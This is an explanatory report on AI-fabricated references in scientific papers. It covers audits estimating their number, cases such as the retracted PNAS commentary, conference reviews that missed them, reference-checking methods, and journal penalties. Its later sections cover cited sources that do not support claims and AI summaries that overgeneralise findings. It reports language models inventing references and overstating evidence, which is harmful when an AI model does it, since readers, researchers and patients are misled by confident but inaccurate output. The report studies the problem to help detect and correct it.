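Zhao and colleagues, of Cornell University, the University of California and other institutions, estimated how many references AI had fabricated. They studied 111 million references in PubMed Central and three collections of preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. They measured how many references had no match in bibliographic databases before language models were widely used, and attributed the later rise above that level to AI fabrication. This method does not identify which references were fabricated.

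| Collection | Subjects | References | Excess rate, August 2025 | Estimated number, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computer science | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (10% sample) | Biomedicine | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

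The matching went in stages:

1. The software extracted the title from each reference and looked for similar titles in a combined copy of two large indexes, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It matched 95.1% of references.
2. Many of the remaining 4.9% were not academic references at all. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, picked these out and the team excluded them, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%.
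3. The team extracted the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeated the search. The unmatched share fell to 1.54%.
4. The software searched Google Scholar for what was left. It accepted a reference if it found a clear match, or consistent signs that several papers had cited a work with the same title.

The last rule keeps obscure but real works from being counted as unmatched, but it also excludes invented titles that several papers have copied from one another. The method checks only titles, so it also misses references in which a model has attached the wrong authors to a real title.

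Suppose, for example, that 0.5% of references had no match in the years before ChatGPT, and that 8,900 of the 1,000,000 references in a later month have no match. At the old rate, 5,000 would have no match, so the excess is 3,900, or 0.39% of all references. Nobody can tell which 3,900 of the 8,900 are the excess, but that isn't necessary to count them. Zhao and colleagues used a regression to estimate the actual excess over time. Their approach depends on a stable baseline, and the unmatched rate stayed fairly steady in all four collections until late 2022.

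The estimate of 146,932 fabricated references in 2025 is partly a projection, because the data end in August and Zhao and colleagues assumed that the trends continued to December. That assumption is plausible, since the August estimates add up to 12,738 and twelve months at that rate would give about 153,000. The estimate's heavy dependence on PubMed Central is a bigger source of uncertainty. Nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from that collection, where the team evidently scaled up from a sample of one paper in ten, and it is the only collection where the two audits disagree.

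Zhao and colleagues found little evidence that the rise comes from a few papers with many unmatched references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by 0.1 points. In PubMed Central, the rises were 1.4 and 0.02 points. On SSRN, both were larger, at 7.4 and 2.0 points. A likely explanation is that authors take a mixture of real and invented references from a model and check only some of them.

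For the audit, Zhao and colleagues also estimated from the wording of arXiv abstracts how heavily authors had used language models. Subfields with more AI-style writing had more fabricated references, with a correlation of 0.441, and the same pattern held across individual papers. This is better evidence of AI's part than timing alone, but the correlation leaves about four-fifths of the variation between subfields unexplained, and an author who polishes an abstract with ChatGPT may still have collected the references by hand.

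### Who cites nonexistent works, and who gets the credit

To find out who cites fabricated works, Zhao and colleagues had to get around the fact that they could not say which unmatched references were fabricated. They gave each one a probability *p* of being an AI invention and a probability *q* of being an ordinary failure to match, with *p* + *q* = 1. In the example above, *p* would be 3,900/8,900, or 44%. For references that did find a match, both are zero. They then fitted the equation

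*y* = α + γ + δ + β*p* + θ*q* + ε

Here *y* is the trait being compared, such as how many papers the last author had published before. The terms γ and δ adjust for field and date, α is a constant and ε is random variation. The coefficient θ measures what distinguishes papers with ordinary matching failures, and β measures how papers with AI-invented references differ from similar papers without unmatched references.

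Last authors on papers with fabricated references had published fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers: 62.1% fewer on arXiv, 62.6% on bioRxiv, 73.2% on SSRN and 27.4% in PubMed Central. Fabrication was also more common in papers by one author or a small team. Newcomers know less of the literature, so they are less likely to notice an invented title, and a lone author has no co-author to catch it.

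By 2025 these authors had largely caught up in output. Their productivity had grown by a factor of 1.93 on arXiv and 3.13 on SSRN, relative to the control group. Zhao and colleagues think AI may be helping inexperienced or careless researchers produce many inaccurate papers. This is possible, but people with few publications are often early in their careers, when output tends to rise quickly anyway. The comparison matched papers by field and date but did not match authors by career stage, so it can't separate the two explanations.

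When fabricated references name real researchers, they tend to name well-known ones. Zhao and colleagues found that, in arXiv references, names credited with nonexistent works were 22.2% less likely than those credited with real works to match any researcher's profile. When they did match, the researchers had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those credited in real references from the same month and field. They were also 6.4 percentage points more likely to have male names. This pattern would be expected if models build references from the names that appear most often in their training data.

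The genuine references in the same papers also went disproportionately to prominent researchers. Zhao and colleagues suspect that many of these came from a model too. If so, AI is shifting credit on a much larger scale than through fabricated references alone. But inexperienced authors may cite the best-known researchers even without AI, so this finding is only suggestive.

### What gets past moderators and journals

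Moderators at arXiv, with help from screening software, reject some submissions. Zhao and colleagues, who include arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, had access to 30,981 rejected manuscripts. By August 2025, an estimated 2.2% of the references in these manuscripts were fabricated, several times the rate in accepted papers. But 78.8% of the nonexistent works cited in submissions appeared in accepted manuscripts, because moderators accept far more manuscripts than they reject. Moderators don't systematically check reference lists, so they probably kept out the remaining 21.2% mostly by rejecting manuscripts for other faults.

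Journals removed few fabricated references before publication. Zhao and colleagues took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references, checked their published versions in PubMed Central, and estimated that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained. This estimate depends on how well the team distinguished fabricated references from ordinary matching failures, because journals would rightly keep a reference to a real work that the databases lack.

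A journal's standing is only a limited guide to how many of its references are fabricated. Zhao and colleagues ranked the journals in PubMed Central by scientific impact and found markedly more fabricated references in the bottom tenth and markedly fewer in the top tenth. Among the rest, rates varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no consistent trend.

Once published, fabricated references can also enter the tools that people use to check references. When a paper cites a work that Google Scholar cannot find, the site may create an entry for it, labeled "CITATION". Anyone who later searches for the title may take the entry as proof that the work exists. Zhao and colleagues found that references to works that appear in Google Scholar only because other papers cite them have become much more common since 2024. Both audits used Google Scholar as a final check, so they may have accepted some fabricated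 references as real because of these entries.

People were citing nonexistent works before ChatGPT existed. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, traced citations of a nonexistent work attributed to Williamson and Piattoeva, two real education researchers, back to papers dated 2019 and 2021. Language models existed by then, but few researchers would have used one to write a paper. Cases like this are part of the baseline that Zhao and colleagues subtract.

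### Why the audits disagree on PubMed Central

The Lancet team found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. It checked about 39 references per paper, so about 0.013% of the references were fabricated. Zhao and colleagues estimated a rate of 0.27% for August 2025. The difference in dates cannot explain why the Lancet figure is lower, because it covers a later period and the rate was still rising.

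The most likely cause is the 23% of references that the Lancet team excluded. A PubMed identifier belongs to a real article, so a fabricated reference should not normally have one. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article writes that few journals ask authors for these identifiers, so publishers or PubMed Central probably add most of them with matching software, which sometimes attaches the wrong article. If so, the audit excluded the fabricated references that the software had correctly left without an identifier, and caught mainly those it had wrongly matched to real articles. A website comment is not strong evidence, but the mechanism is plausible.

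This is also numerically plausible, since the overall rate would reach 0.27% if only about 1.1% of the excluded references were fabricated, which is below the rate Zhao and colleagues found on SSRN. It is easy to test, because at that rate a random sample of 2,000 excluded references should contain about 22 fabricated ones.

The Lancet check's strict filters probably explain less of the gap. To account for all of it alone, they would have to have missed about 19 of every 20 fabricated references they examined. They likely missed some, since İlter's software at first classed eight of the 13 fabricated references in his corrected audit as partial matches because their titles resembled those of real works. If the Lancet filters missed the same proportion, the true rate among the references they checked would be about 0.034%, still far below 0.27%. The title matching that Zhao and colleagues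 used could also miss fabricated titles that closely resemble real ones, so losses of this kind would lower both estimates.

The excess may also include errors unrelated to AI. The baseline removes ordinary matching failures only if they are as common as they were before 2023. These failures may have become more common, for instance because recent papers cite new works that the indexes have not yet added, or because authors now cite more blog posts and software documentation. Before Google Scholar was searched, 1.54% of references were unmatched, so a fairly small increase in ordinary failures could add 0.27 percentage points.

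However, such failures would have to make up about 95% of the excess in PubMed Central to explain the whole gap. That is unlikely because the unmatched rate rose at about the same time in four collections whose references came from different sources and software. The Lancet team's count, which used a different method, also began rising sharply in mid-2024. Paper mills cannot explain the gap either, because both audits would count the references that mills invent.

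The gap between the two estimates is smaller for papers than for references. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of PubMed Central papers with a few unmatched references rose by 1.4 percentage points, while the Lancet team found fabricated references in 0.22% of papers in 2025. The first figure is six or seven times the second. An audit that misses most fabricated references would produce this pattern, because detecting one is enough to count the paper. It would also undercount the fabricated references in each paper, so the 91% of affected papers found to have only one or two may have more.

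The Lancet figure is best treated as a minimum because it probably leaves out most of the fabricated references in PubMed Central. Nearly all the references it does count are fabricated. The higher estimate by Zhao and colleagues is probably closer to the true number, though some of the difference may come from ordinary citation errors. If the Lancet rate were right for PubMed Central, Zhao and colleagues' total for 2025 would fall from 146,932 to a little under 60,000.

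### Other counts and newer models

In April 2026, a month before both audits, Naddaf and Quill published an analysis in *Nature*, "Hallucinated citations are polluting the scientific literature". According to Retraction Watch, its main finding is that AI may have put "invalid references" into tens of thousands of works published in 2025. This fits the higher estimate, from Zhao and colleagues, better. If papers with fabricated references averaged three each, that estimate would mean about 49,000 affected papers in the team's four collections. At the Lancet team's rate of one paper in 458, even 20,000 affected papers would require more than nine million publications. The comparison is rough because "invalid" may cover more than nonexistent works.

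For his corrected audit, İlter read the reference lists of the same 50 survey papers, which appeared on arXiv between September 2025 and January 2026, from the authors' source files and examined every doubtful entry. Of the 9,012 references he could check, 13 were fabricated, a rate of 0.14% (95% confidence interval 0.08% to 0.25%). This is well below the 0.39% that Zhao and colleagues estimated for arXiv as a whole. But 11 of the 13 were in two papers, and the interval treats references as independent, so the real uncertainty is much larger. One more paper with several fabricated references could have changed the rate considerably.

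Nine of the thirteen are what İlter calls chimeric references, which combine details of real publications into one that does not exist. One gives the correct arXiv identifier of a well-known paper on the Self-Refine method, but with invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. Software that only tests whether an identifier works would accept it. İlter's program flagged only two of the nine when it compared author names, and he found the other seven by reading the entries.

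*Chimeric references* are also hard to classify as either fabrications or errors. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of papers on computing education, counts a reference as hallucinated if its title and venue are real but its authors are all wrong, whereas Zhao and colleagues would count the title as matched. The audit started with 464 suspicious references and confirmed by hand that 30 of them, in 14 papers, were hallucinated. All 30 were in the most recent papers, and the number at the field's SIGCSE Technical Symposium rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

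The rise may not continue at this pace, because some newer models invent far fewer references. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, used the original prompts to repeat the experiment in which GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its references. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated any, although some other recent models still did. Neither large audit could have detected this improvement, because the data of Zhao and colleagues end in August 2025 and the Lancet team's end in February 2026. Given the delay before publication, even the latest papers in them were written with older models.

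## How fabricated references pass review, and what journals and archives do about them

Fabricated references can end up in a paper even when its authors apparently started with real sources. On 29 September 2025, the leading American journal *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published a commentary on immune tissue in the membranes around the ageing brain. Most of its dozen or so references do not appear in public databases. PNAS retracted the commentary on 6 July 2026.

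*谁的锅？* ("Whose fault is it?"; Li and Mei, 2026) describes the retraction notice. The retracted paper's two authors, researchers at Israeli universities, admitted that they had used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to turn PubMed identifiers into formatted references and had not checked the result. They had also made a figure with generative AI, which PNAS does not allow unless the research is about the software.

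### From the author's tool to the printed page

A PubMed identifier is a serial number that doesn't indicate what the article is about. Software that looks the number up in PubMed gets the right record. A language model that doesn't look it up has only the digits and the rest of the conversation to work from, so it writes a reference that would suit the subject. Whatever Copilot did with these numbers, the authors got back what looked like a reference list on their topic. They probably saw the job as typing, and few people check a typed list against the original articles.

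Other authors have given similar explanations. Retraction Watch's *Controversial comet theory struck by two new retractions* (2026) reports that a retracted PLOS paper on a disputed comet theory had at least 43 incorrect references, which a co-author blamed on the AI that had formatted them. Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* describes another author who asked ChatGPT to make sure that a paper's references contained no mistakes. The published list credited a co-founder of Retraction Watch with an article he never wrote. Topaz, who led the Lancet audit, told Lin that he had asked a chatbot only to polish his prose.

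In all four cases, the authors said they had chosen their sources before using AI. If an author checks the references and then has a chatbot tidy the manuscript, the chatbot can change them, and the journal may print a list the author never checked. These accounts may be self-serving, since asking a chatbot to format references is less embarrassing than asking it to supply them. But Topaz had no need to tell his story, and it shows that the mistake can happen to someone who knows the risk.

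Strict citation instructions may make a chatbot's references less reliable. *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Davis and Mahmoud, 2026) examined 36 academic-style documents written by four AI systems, including Copilot. Documents written under stricter citation requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references. The sample is small, but the result makes sense, because a model that must give a full reference cannot leave out the parts it does not know.

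Editors and reviewers mostly read a paper's argument and take its references on trust. Editors can make the same mistake in their own writing. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* mentions an editorial that editors of a higher-education journal helped to write, in which at least nine of the 31 references did not exist or had the wrong journal or authors.

Reviewers also have reasons to hurry. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, describe how language processing conferences have lowered the qualifications for reviewers as submissions have grown. Reviewers often get papers on unfamiliar subjects, and organisers may reject a reviewer's own submissions if the reviews are late. Under these rules, a reviewer has little incentive to look up 40 references.

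Sometimes the peer review itself is suspect. In May 2026, the *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted a paper on biased algorithms by an American high-school student. The student had used AI to find and understand sources and had not checked the references. According to Li and Mei, the journal also cited evidence that someone had manipulated the peer review, but it would not give details.

### What reviewers missed at AI conferences

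GPTZero, a Canadian company that sells AI-detection software, ran its reference checker on 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Its staff then confirmed 100 "hallucinated" references in 53 papers, about 1% of those checked. Each paper had three to five reviewers, and NeurIPS reviewers, more than most, could be expected to spot invented references because many of them study language models. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) sorts the 100 references by their most obvious fault.

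| Most obvious fault | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Everything is invented | 66 | An article on avatars by "John Smith and Jane Doe" |
| Real and invented details are mixed | 27 | A real paper on a reasoning test called MuSR, with two authors missing, one added and the wrong conference |
| The identifier belongs to another paper | 4 | An arXiv number that opens an unrelated paper |
| The model left a template unfilled | 2 | A paper by "Firstname Lastname and Others" |
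| The title is plausible but does not exist | 1 | A 2023 article on the inner workings of GPT-2, credited to "Nanda, N." |

The MuSR entry is an incorrect reference to a real paper, and the same may be true of others among the 27. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding many fabrications, but it published all 100, so anyone can look them up. The more serious limitation is that the list contains only what GPTZero's software flagged, and nobody knows how many fabrications the software missed.

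Ansari plausibly argues that these references got through review because each looked genuine in several ways. A busy reviewer might check whether the title suits the field, the link works or the authors' names are familiar, and an invented reference can pass any of these checks. In 29 cases, a secondary feature was a link that worked but led to the wrong paper.

Ansari's main finding, that all 100 references combined at least two kinds of fault, is much weaker. Ansari, the only coder, gave every reference both a primary and a secondary category, which guaranteed the result. The most common secondary category, with 63 cases, was a plausible title, which a language model would be expected to write.

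The unfilled templates that got into print, such as "Firstname Lastname", suggest a simpler explanation, that hardly anyone read the reference lists. The authors could have added some of these entries after the review, when they prepared their final versions, but late additions can't explain every case. GPTZero also found more than 50 hallucinated references in papers then under review for ICLR 2026, another leading AI conference, and reviewers had given some of those papers an average of 8 out of 10.

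One of the 100 references had already appeared in the first version of another group's preprint, and later versions corrected it. Ansari thinks a model learned the reference from that preprint and repeated it. But a person is at least as likely to have copied it, since Topaz and colleagues found that models almost never reproduced published fabrications.

Sakai and colleagues confirmed hallucinated references in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025 at three language-processing conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. At EMNLP in late 2025, 154 papers, or 3.7%, had them. Of these, 105 were in the main programme or in *Findings*, the companion series for other accepted papers, so the problem extended beyond workshops.

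These rates are not comparable with the 1% at NeurIPS. Sakai and colleagues also counted a reference as hallucinated if it resembled a real paper but had at least two main details wrong, such as the authors and the venue. But they examined only references that mentioned arXiv or an ACL venue, so they will have missed invented references credited to other venues.

Their study also shows how much work it takes to confirm that a reference is hallucinated. The software extracted 741,656 references from 17,842 papers and flagged 4,104 of them, in 2,950 papers. When the team checked by hand, only 295 of those papers, one in ten, had a hallucinated reference. The audit of computing-education papers could confirm only about one in 15 of its suspicious references.

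A paper with several flagged references is much more likely to contain a fabricated one than a paper with only one flag. The table, calculated from Sakai and colleagues' counts, shows the results of checking only papers with at least a given number of flagged references.

| Minimum number of flags | Papers to check | Papers confirmed | Precision | Share of the 295 found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,950 | 295 | 10% | 100% |
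| 2 | 694 | 172 | 25% | 58% |
| 3 | 168 | 96 | 57% | 33% |
| 4 | 77 | 59 | 77% | 20% |

Sakai and colleagues recommend a closer look at any paper with three or four flagged references. That would save a lot of work, but a conference that checked only papers with at least four would miss four out of five affected papers, because most have only one or two invented references.

### How reference checkers work

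Reference-checking software looks up each entry in open databases such as Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. If the entry includes an identifier, the software can compare the entry with the record registered under that identifier, as the Lancet team did. Otherwise it has to search by title, which is less reliable.

The title in a reference rarely matches the one in a database character for character, so the software needs a rule for how close is close enough. Sakai and colleagues counted the single-character changes, *d*, needed to turn one title into the other, and calculated the similarity as 1 − *d*/*L*, where *L* is the length of the longer title. Their software flagged a reference if no title in the databases had a similarity of at least 0.9.

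In a made-up example, Okafor and Lind have published "Evening caffeine and sleep onset in hospital nurses", a title of 51 characters. If an author citing it leaves out "hospital", nine characters disappear, the similarity is 1 − 9/51 = 0.82, and the software flags the citation even though the article is real. If a model invents a study called "Morning caffeine and sleep onset in hospital nurses", only three letters differ, the similarity is 0.94, and the software accepts a citation to an article that does not exist.

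The Lancet team used a language model to match titles that differ in wording but mean the same thing. beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*, which reproduces part of the letter, gives the example of a reference titled "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID". The real title has "during the transition to early adulthood" in place of "in young adults" and spells out "intellectual disabilities". A character-by-character comparison would treat these as different works, though a reader would guess that they are the same. The drawback is that a model that matches titles this loosely may also accept an invented title that resembles a real one.

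Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, took 100 references from Consensus and Undermind, two AI search tools for academics, and ran them through a checker called Scholar Sidekick. It matched 93, of which 14 had small errors, and flagged the other seven as suspicious, but all seven were real works. Some had no DOI, some had appeared under a different title in an earlier version, and one was missing a word from its title, so that "Cite Unseen" became "Unseen".

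This agrees with Badalova and Mayr's comparison, in which even the checker with the fewest false alarms raised many of them and missed almost half of the faulty references. An editor can therefore use such a tool to decide which references to look up, but should not reject a paper on its results alone. A checker also won't catch a citation to a real work that doesn't support the claim, because the work exists.

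Old, obscure and foreign-language works are especially likely to cause false alarms. A pamphlet from 1910 or a report from a small charity may have no DOI and no entry in any of the databases. If an author translates a Chinese or Russian title into English, the translation may not match a record kept in the original language. In these cases the checker can only report that it found nothing, as it would for an invented work.

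Neither conference study had to deal with much of this. Sakai and colleagues looked only for papers that the ACL and arXiv databases should contain, and GPTZero's staff checked by hand to separate archival sources and indexing gaps from references that were probably invented. A history journal would need to do far more checking by hand. Otherwise, authors who cite literature in several languages would have to answer many more queries than authors who cite recent English-language articles.

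A more reliable approach is to keep the language model from writing references. Tay describes a design that several academic search tools appear to use. The software retrieves papers and labels their records R1, R2 and so on. The model writes its answer with these labels in place of references. A conventional script then checks that each label belongs to a retrieved record. If one doesn't, the script sends the draft back. Otherwise, it replaces the labels with references from the database.

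Tay found no fabricated references among his 100, but a sample that small can't rule out a rate of up to about 3%. The method also depends on clean databases, because a script will copy any fake records they contain. But it suits the job Copilot was given for the PNAS paper, since a script that looked up the PubMed identifiers would have returned real references.

### What archives and journals do

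arXiv has the harshest penalty so far. Authors may use AI, but according to Tay they can lose the right to submit for a year if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what a language model wrote. After that, arXiv will take their papers only once a peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted them. Such evidence includes hallucinated references, and chatbot remarks or placeholder data left in the text.

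Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced the rule in a thread on X and explained it in an interview with *Nature*. ArXiv posted no formal notice on its own site, so many authors may not know of the rule.

Journals have mostly responded by screening references. After the Lancet audit appeared in May 2026, a spokesperson for the *Science* journals told STAT, a health news site, that they already used automated tools and had found no fabricated references in their published papers. That result is reassuring only if the tools catch most fabrications. *The New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* also had reference-checking tools, while PLOS was still looking for one. Li and Mei, who report these replies, add that Topaz and colleagues want every publisher to run such checks before peer review, and want databases of research misconduct and error to record fabricated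 references as a separate category.

A journal that has published a fabricated reference can correct the paper or retract it. In December 2025, a Springer Nature journal withdrew a paper on fertility in Hong Kong two months after publishing it. The senior author resigned as associate dean, and the University of Hong Kong said the first author, a doctoral student, would go through its disciplinary process. Springer Nature also retracted a book on machine learning because it could not verify 25 of the book's 46 references.

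The editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* went further than most by writing to scholars whom an author had falsely cited, according to Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026). One of them, Sarah Richardson, was surprised to hear of it. Such letters could also help find fabrications, because researchers are a more reliable source than any database on what they have written.

These cases are exceptions. When the Lancet audit came out, journals had corrected or retracted only about 45 (1.6%) of the 2,810 papers in which it had found fabricated references.

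This does not mean that journals had refused to act on the rest. Most editors probably did not know about the problem in their own papers until the audit. The rate was also highest among the newest papers, which were only a few months old, while PNAS took nine months to retract its commentary. About 9% of the audit's flags were probably false alarms, so some of the papers may need no correction. Repeating the count a year later would better show how willing journals are to act.

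### Penalties and honest mistakes

Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of *JAMA* and *JAMA Pediatrics*, want journals to retract any paper that contains a hallucinated reference. They argue in a commentary published with the audit, which Retraction Watch summarises, that authors are responsible for everything in a paper. Bauchner considers fabricated references a form of misconduct.

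Such a rule is attractive mainly because nobody has to prove intent. An editor cannot tell whether an author asked a chatbot to format references or to make them up, and anyone who gets caught can claim they only wanted formatting. Authors can also avoid the penalty easily, since looking up the titles of 40 references takes less than an hour, which is little compared with the months spent on a paper.

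One objection, raised by a person Retraction Watch interviewed about the audit, is that misconduct, as universities define it, requires intent. The same person said the decision belongs to the author's institution. Formal cases can also fail. Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026) reports that in September 2026, Sweden's national committee on research misconduct dismissed a case against a professor whose book allegedly contained hallucinated references. The professor had disputed the allegation.

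Sakai and colleagues object to automatic penalties for a different reason. Authors often copy references from Google Scholar, reference managers or other papers, which may already contain the error, as probably happened with the wrong title for *AugMix*. Sakai and colleagues would rather give authors a tool to check their references before submission. At the conferences they studied, a penalty based on software flags alone would have punished nine papers without a confirmed hallucination for every paper with one.

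That is a good argument for checking by hand before punishing anyone, and arXiv's demand for incontrovertible evidence may address that concern. It is a weaker argument for letting authors off altogether, because someone who copies a reference without opening the work has still vouched for it, whether the error came from a chatbot or a website.

Retraction also seems too severe in many cases. Of the 53 NeurIPS papers, 49 had only one or two of the 100 fabricated references. If a fabricated reference only gives background in the introduction, the experiment may still be sound, and retraction would withdraw its results too. Ansari argues that such errors do harm, because readers cannot trace the claim and credit may go to people who did not do the work. Both points are true, but a published correction would address them.

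The PNAS commentary, by contrast, reported no experiment of its own, so with most of its references gone, readers had little left to rely on. Topaz and colleagues make a similar distinction when they ask for prompt corrections or retractions where fabricated references affect a paper's conclusions.

Severe penalties would also fall mainly on newcomers, since Zhao and colleagues found that the last authors on affected papers had published much less than their peers. A year without arXiv could harm a doctoral student looking for a first job more than it would a professor. Penalties also deter only authors who expect to be caught, and if journals act on fewer than 2% of affected papers, even a harsh penalty is unlikely to be applied. Ansari proposes that conferences check every submission and send authors the results before review begins. Authors could then easily correct honest mistakes, and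 those who left invented references in place would have no good excuse.

There is still no good evidence that any of these measures has lowered the rate of fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues' arXiv data end before Dietterich announced the ban, and the Lancet audit found that the rate was still rising in early 2026.

If the rate falls, it will be hard to tell why. Queen and Zou count citation fabrication among the findings about language models that have "expired", meaning that by September 2026 the fitted effect had shrunk to a fifth of its original size or less. Better models could therefore reduce fabricated references even if journals and archives did nothing. A fall on arXiv would be stronger evidence that the ban worked if similar archives without a ban saw no such fall over the same months.

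## When the source is real but does not support the claim

Better models and reference checkers may eliminate invented references, but a real reference can still mislead. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* tested AI tools on four heart-disease topics and found no fabricated references in lists of up to ten. In longer lists, ChatGPT-5 fabricated ten references, all after the eleventh entry. Someone who asks for short lists can therefore mostly expect real papers, but those papers may not support what an AI system writes about them.

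This kind of error is also much harder to check for, because someone has to read the cited work and judge whether it supports the claim. The work may be behind a paywall, the relevant evidence may be in a table deep in the paper, and two careful readers may disagree about what it shows.

Such a citation also looks normal. Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026) planted one in the introduction to *FACTUM*. They wrote that citations increase readers' trust and gave two numbered sources, one of which was Shakespeare's sonnets. The sonnets do deal with trust, so the entry is somewhat plausible. In the paper's last paragraph, they revealed the trick and asked whether the reader had noticed.

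*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, proposes asking whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for the reader's purpose. A study of 42 mice may fully support a sentence about mice and still be a poor reason to change a patient's dose. Citation checkers have mostly checked whether a source exists. *MuninAI* (2026), which reviews several of them, singles out CiteTracer for treating existence and support as separate questions.

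### Checking one claim at a time

The usual way to test support is to split a text into single claims and compare each with evidence. Sewon Min and colleagues did this in FActScore (2023) for AI-written biographies, using Wikipedia as the evidence. In SAFE (2024), Jerry Wei and colleagues instead had a language model run Google searches for each claim. Both methods estimate whether claims are true, whereas a citation check must compare each claim with the cited work alone. The result can differ from whether the claim is true, because the cited work may contain errors or leave out facts.

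Suppose an AI assistant writes this about the fictional study of nurses and coffee:

> Hospital nurses who drank coffee after 6 p.m. took eleven minutes longer to fall asleep and made more mistakes the next day. Evening coffee therefore delays sleep in adults (Okafor and Lind, 2019).

Suppose also that Okafor and Lind compared nurses who already drank evening coffee with nurses who didn't, and never looked at their work.

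| Claim | What the article contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital nurses who drank coffee after 6 p.m. took eleven minutes longer to fall asleep. | The same finding, in the results | Supported |
| Hospital nurses who drank coffee after 6 p.m. made more mistakes the next day. | Nothing on mistakes | Unsupported |
| Evening coffee delays sleep in adults. | A difference between two groups of nurses | Unsupported, because it is too broad and assumes a cause |

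The article supports one claim in three, but that figure depends on how the software splits the text. If the software also lists "some hospital nurses drink coffee" and "some hospital nurses drink coffee after 6 p.m.", the article supports three claims in five for the same paragraph. The software must also replace "they" with the people it refers to, and decide whether the citation covers both sentences or only the last. The check never tests whether the conclusion follows, because "therefore" is not part of any single claim.

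The search for evidence can also fail, because many systems retrieve only a few likely passages from the source. In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, the right passage came first in 75% of searches and among the top three in 91.9%. Software that read only the top passage would miss the evidence for one claim in four and might reject sound claims. The claim about mistakes at work is even harder to check, because the software has to search the whole article, including the tables and appendices, to establish that it contains nothing on a subject.

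The judge then decides whether the source supports the claim. A lenient judge might accept the claim about adults, since nurses are adults and the difference was real. A strict one would object that nurses work odd hours, and that those who drink coffee at night may sleep badly for other reasons. *BibAgent* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) warns that a language model acting as judge may repeat the sentence it is supposed to test and then justify its verdict confidently.

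Human judges also disagree sometimes. For *FACTUM*, two assessors checked 100 of a model's verdicts. Their agreement with each other was 0.71, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the model's agreement with them was 0.68. On a narrow question like this, a model can therefore agree with people about as well as they agree with each other, but a study that relies on a model still has to allow for its mistakes.

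### Medical answers and their sources

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used a system called SourceCheckup to check medical answers claim by claim. *Generating Medical Errors*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes the first version of the study. Software generated 1,200 questions like those on medical forums, and five language models answered them and gave sources. Another model then split the answers into statements and compared them with the sources, checking more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. Its judgments matched the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors' judgments matched one another.

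Between about 50% and 90% of responses, depending on the model, contained something that their sources did not support. This was partly because four of the five models hallucinated a good share of their sources. But even when GPT-4 could search, about 30% of its statements were still unsupported, and nearly half of its responses had at least one such statement.

Those two figures for GPT-4 are compatible only if the unsupported statements were concentrated in some of the responses. If each statement had an independent 30% chance of being unsupported, a response with five statements would have an 83% chance of containing at least one unsupported statement. So some responses were probably fully supported, while others had little to do with the pages they cited. This would happen if the search sometimes returned the wrong pages and the model answered from memory anyway.

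GPT-4 is now several generations old, so current rates may be much lower. Wu and colleagues also did not measure how much of the advice was wrong. For example, a model may give the correct dose of a drug from its training but cite a page that never mentions the dose. This does not harm the patient, but a doctor who opens the page to confirm the dose has to look for another source.

### Summaries that claim more than the study did

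A model can go beyond its source even when it is given the source and asked only to summarize it. A short summary has no room for every qualification that limits a finding. If a summary of Okafor and Lind drops "hospital nurses" and changes "took longer to fall asleep" to "take longer to fall asleep", it turns a finding about one group at one time into a general claim about coffee drinkers. The change is easy to overlook because almost every word still comes from the article.

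*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most models generalised more broadly than the originals, even when prompted for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26–73% of cases.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries with summaries by people and found an odds ratio of 4.85 for broad generalisations (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). They write in the abstract that the AI summaries were "nearly five times more likely" to contain them. This slightly overstates the result, because an odds ratio is not a ratio of probabilities. If 20% of the human summaries generalised too broadly, their odds would be 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of 1.21 for the AI summaries, which is a probability of 55%, less than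 three times the human rate. The gap is still large and should worry anyone who reads AI summaries in place of papers.

The same tendency appears in texts that could affect treatment. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* tested how well a GPT model and a Gemini model drafted updates to a guideline on peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a rare blood cancer. Both models tended to describe modest effects as "practice-changing", and Gemini often presented early-phase results as the standard of care. A doctor who reads that a drug is standard may prescribe it when the evidence may only justify testing it further.

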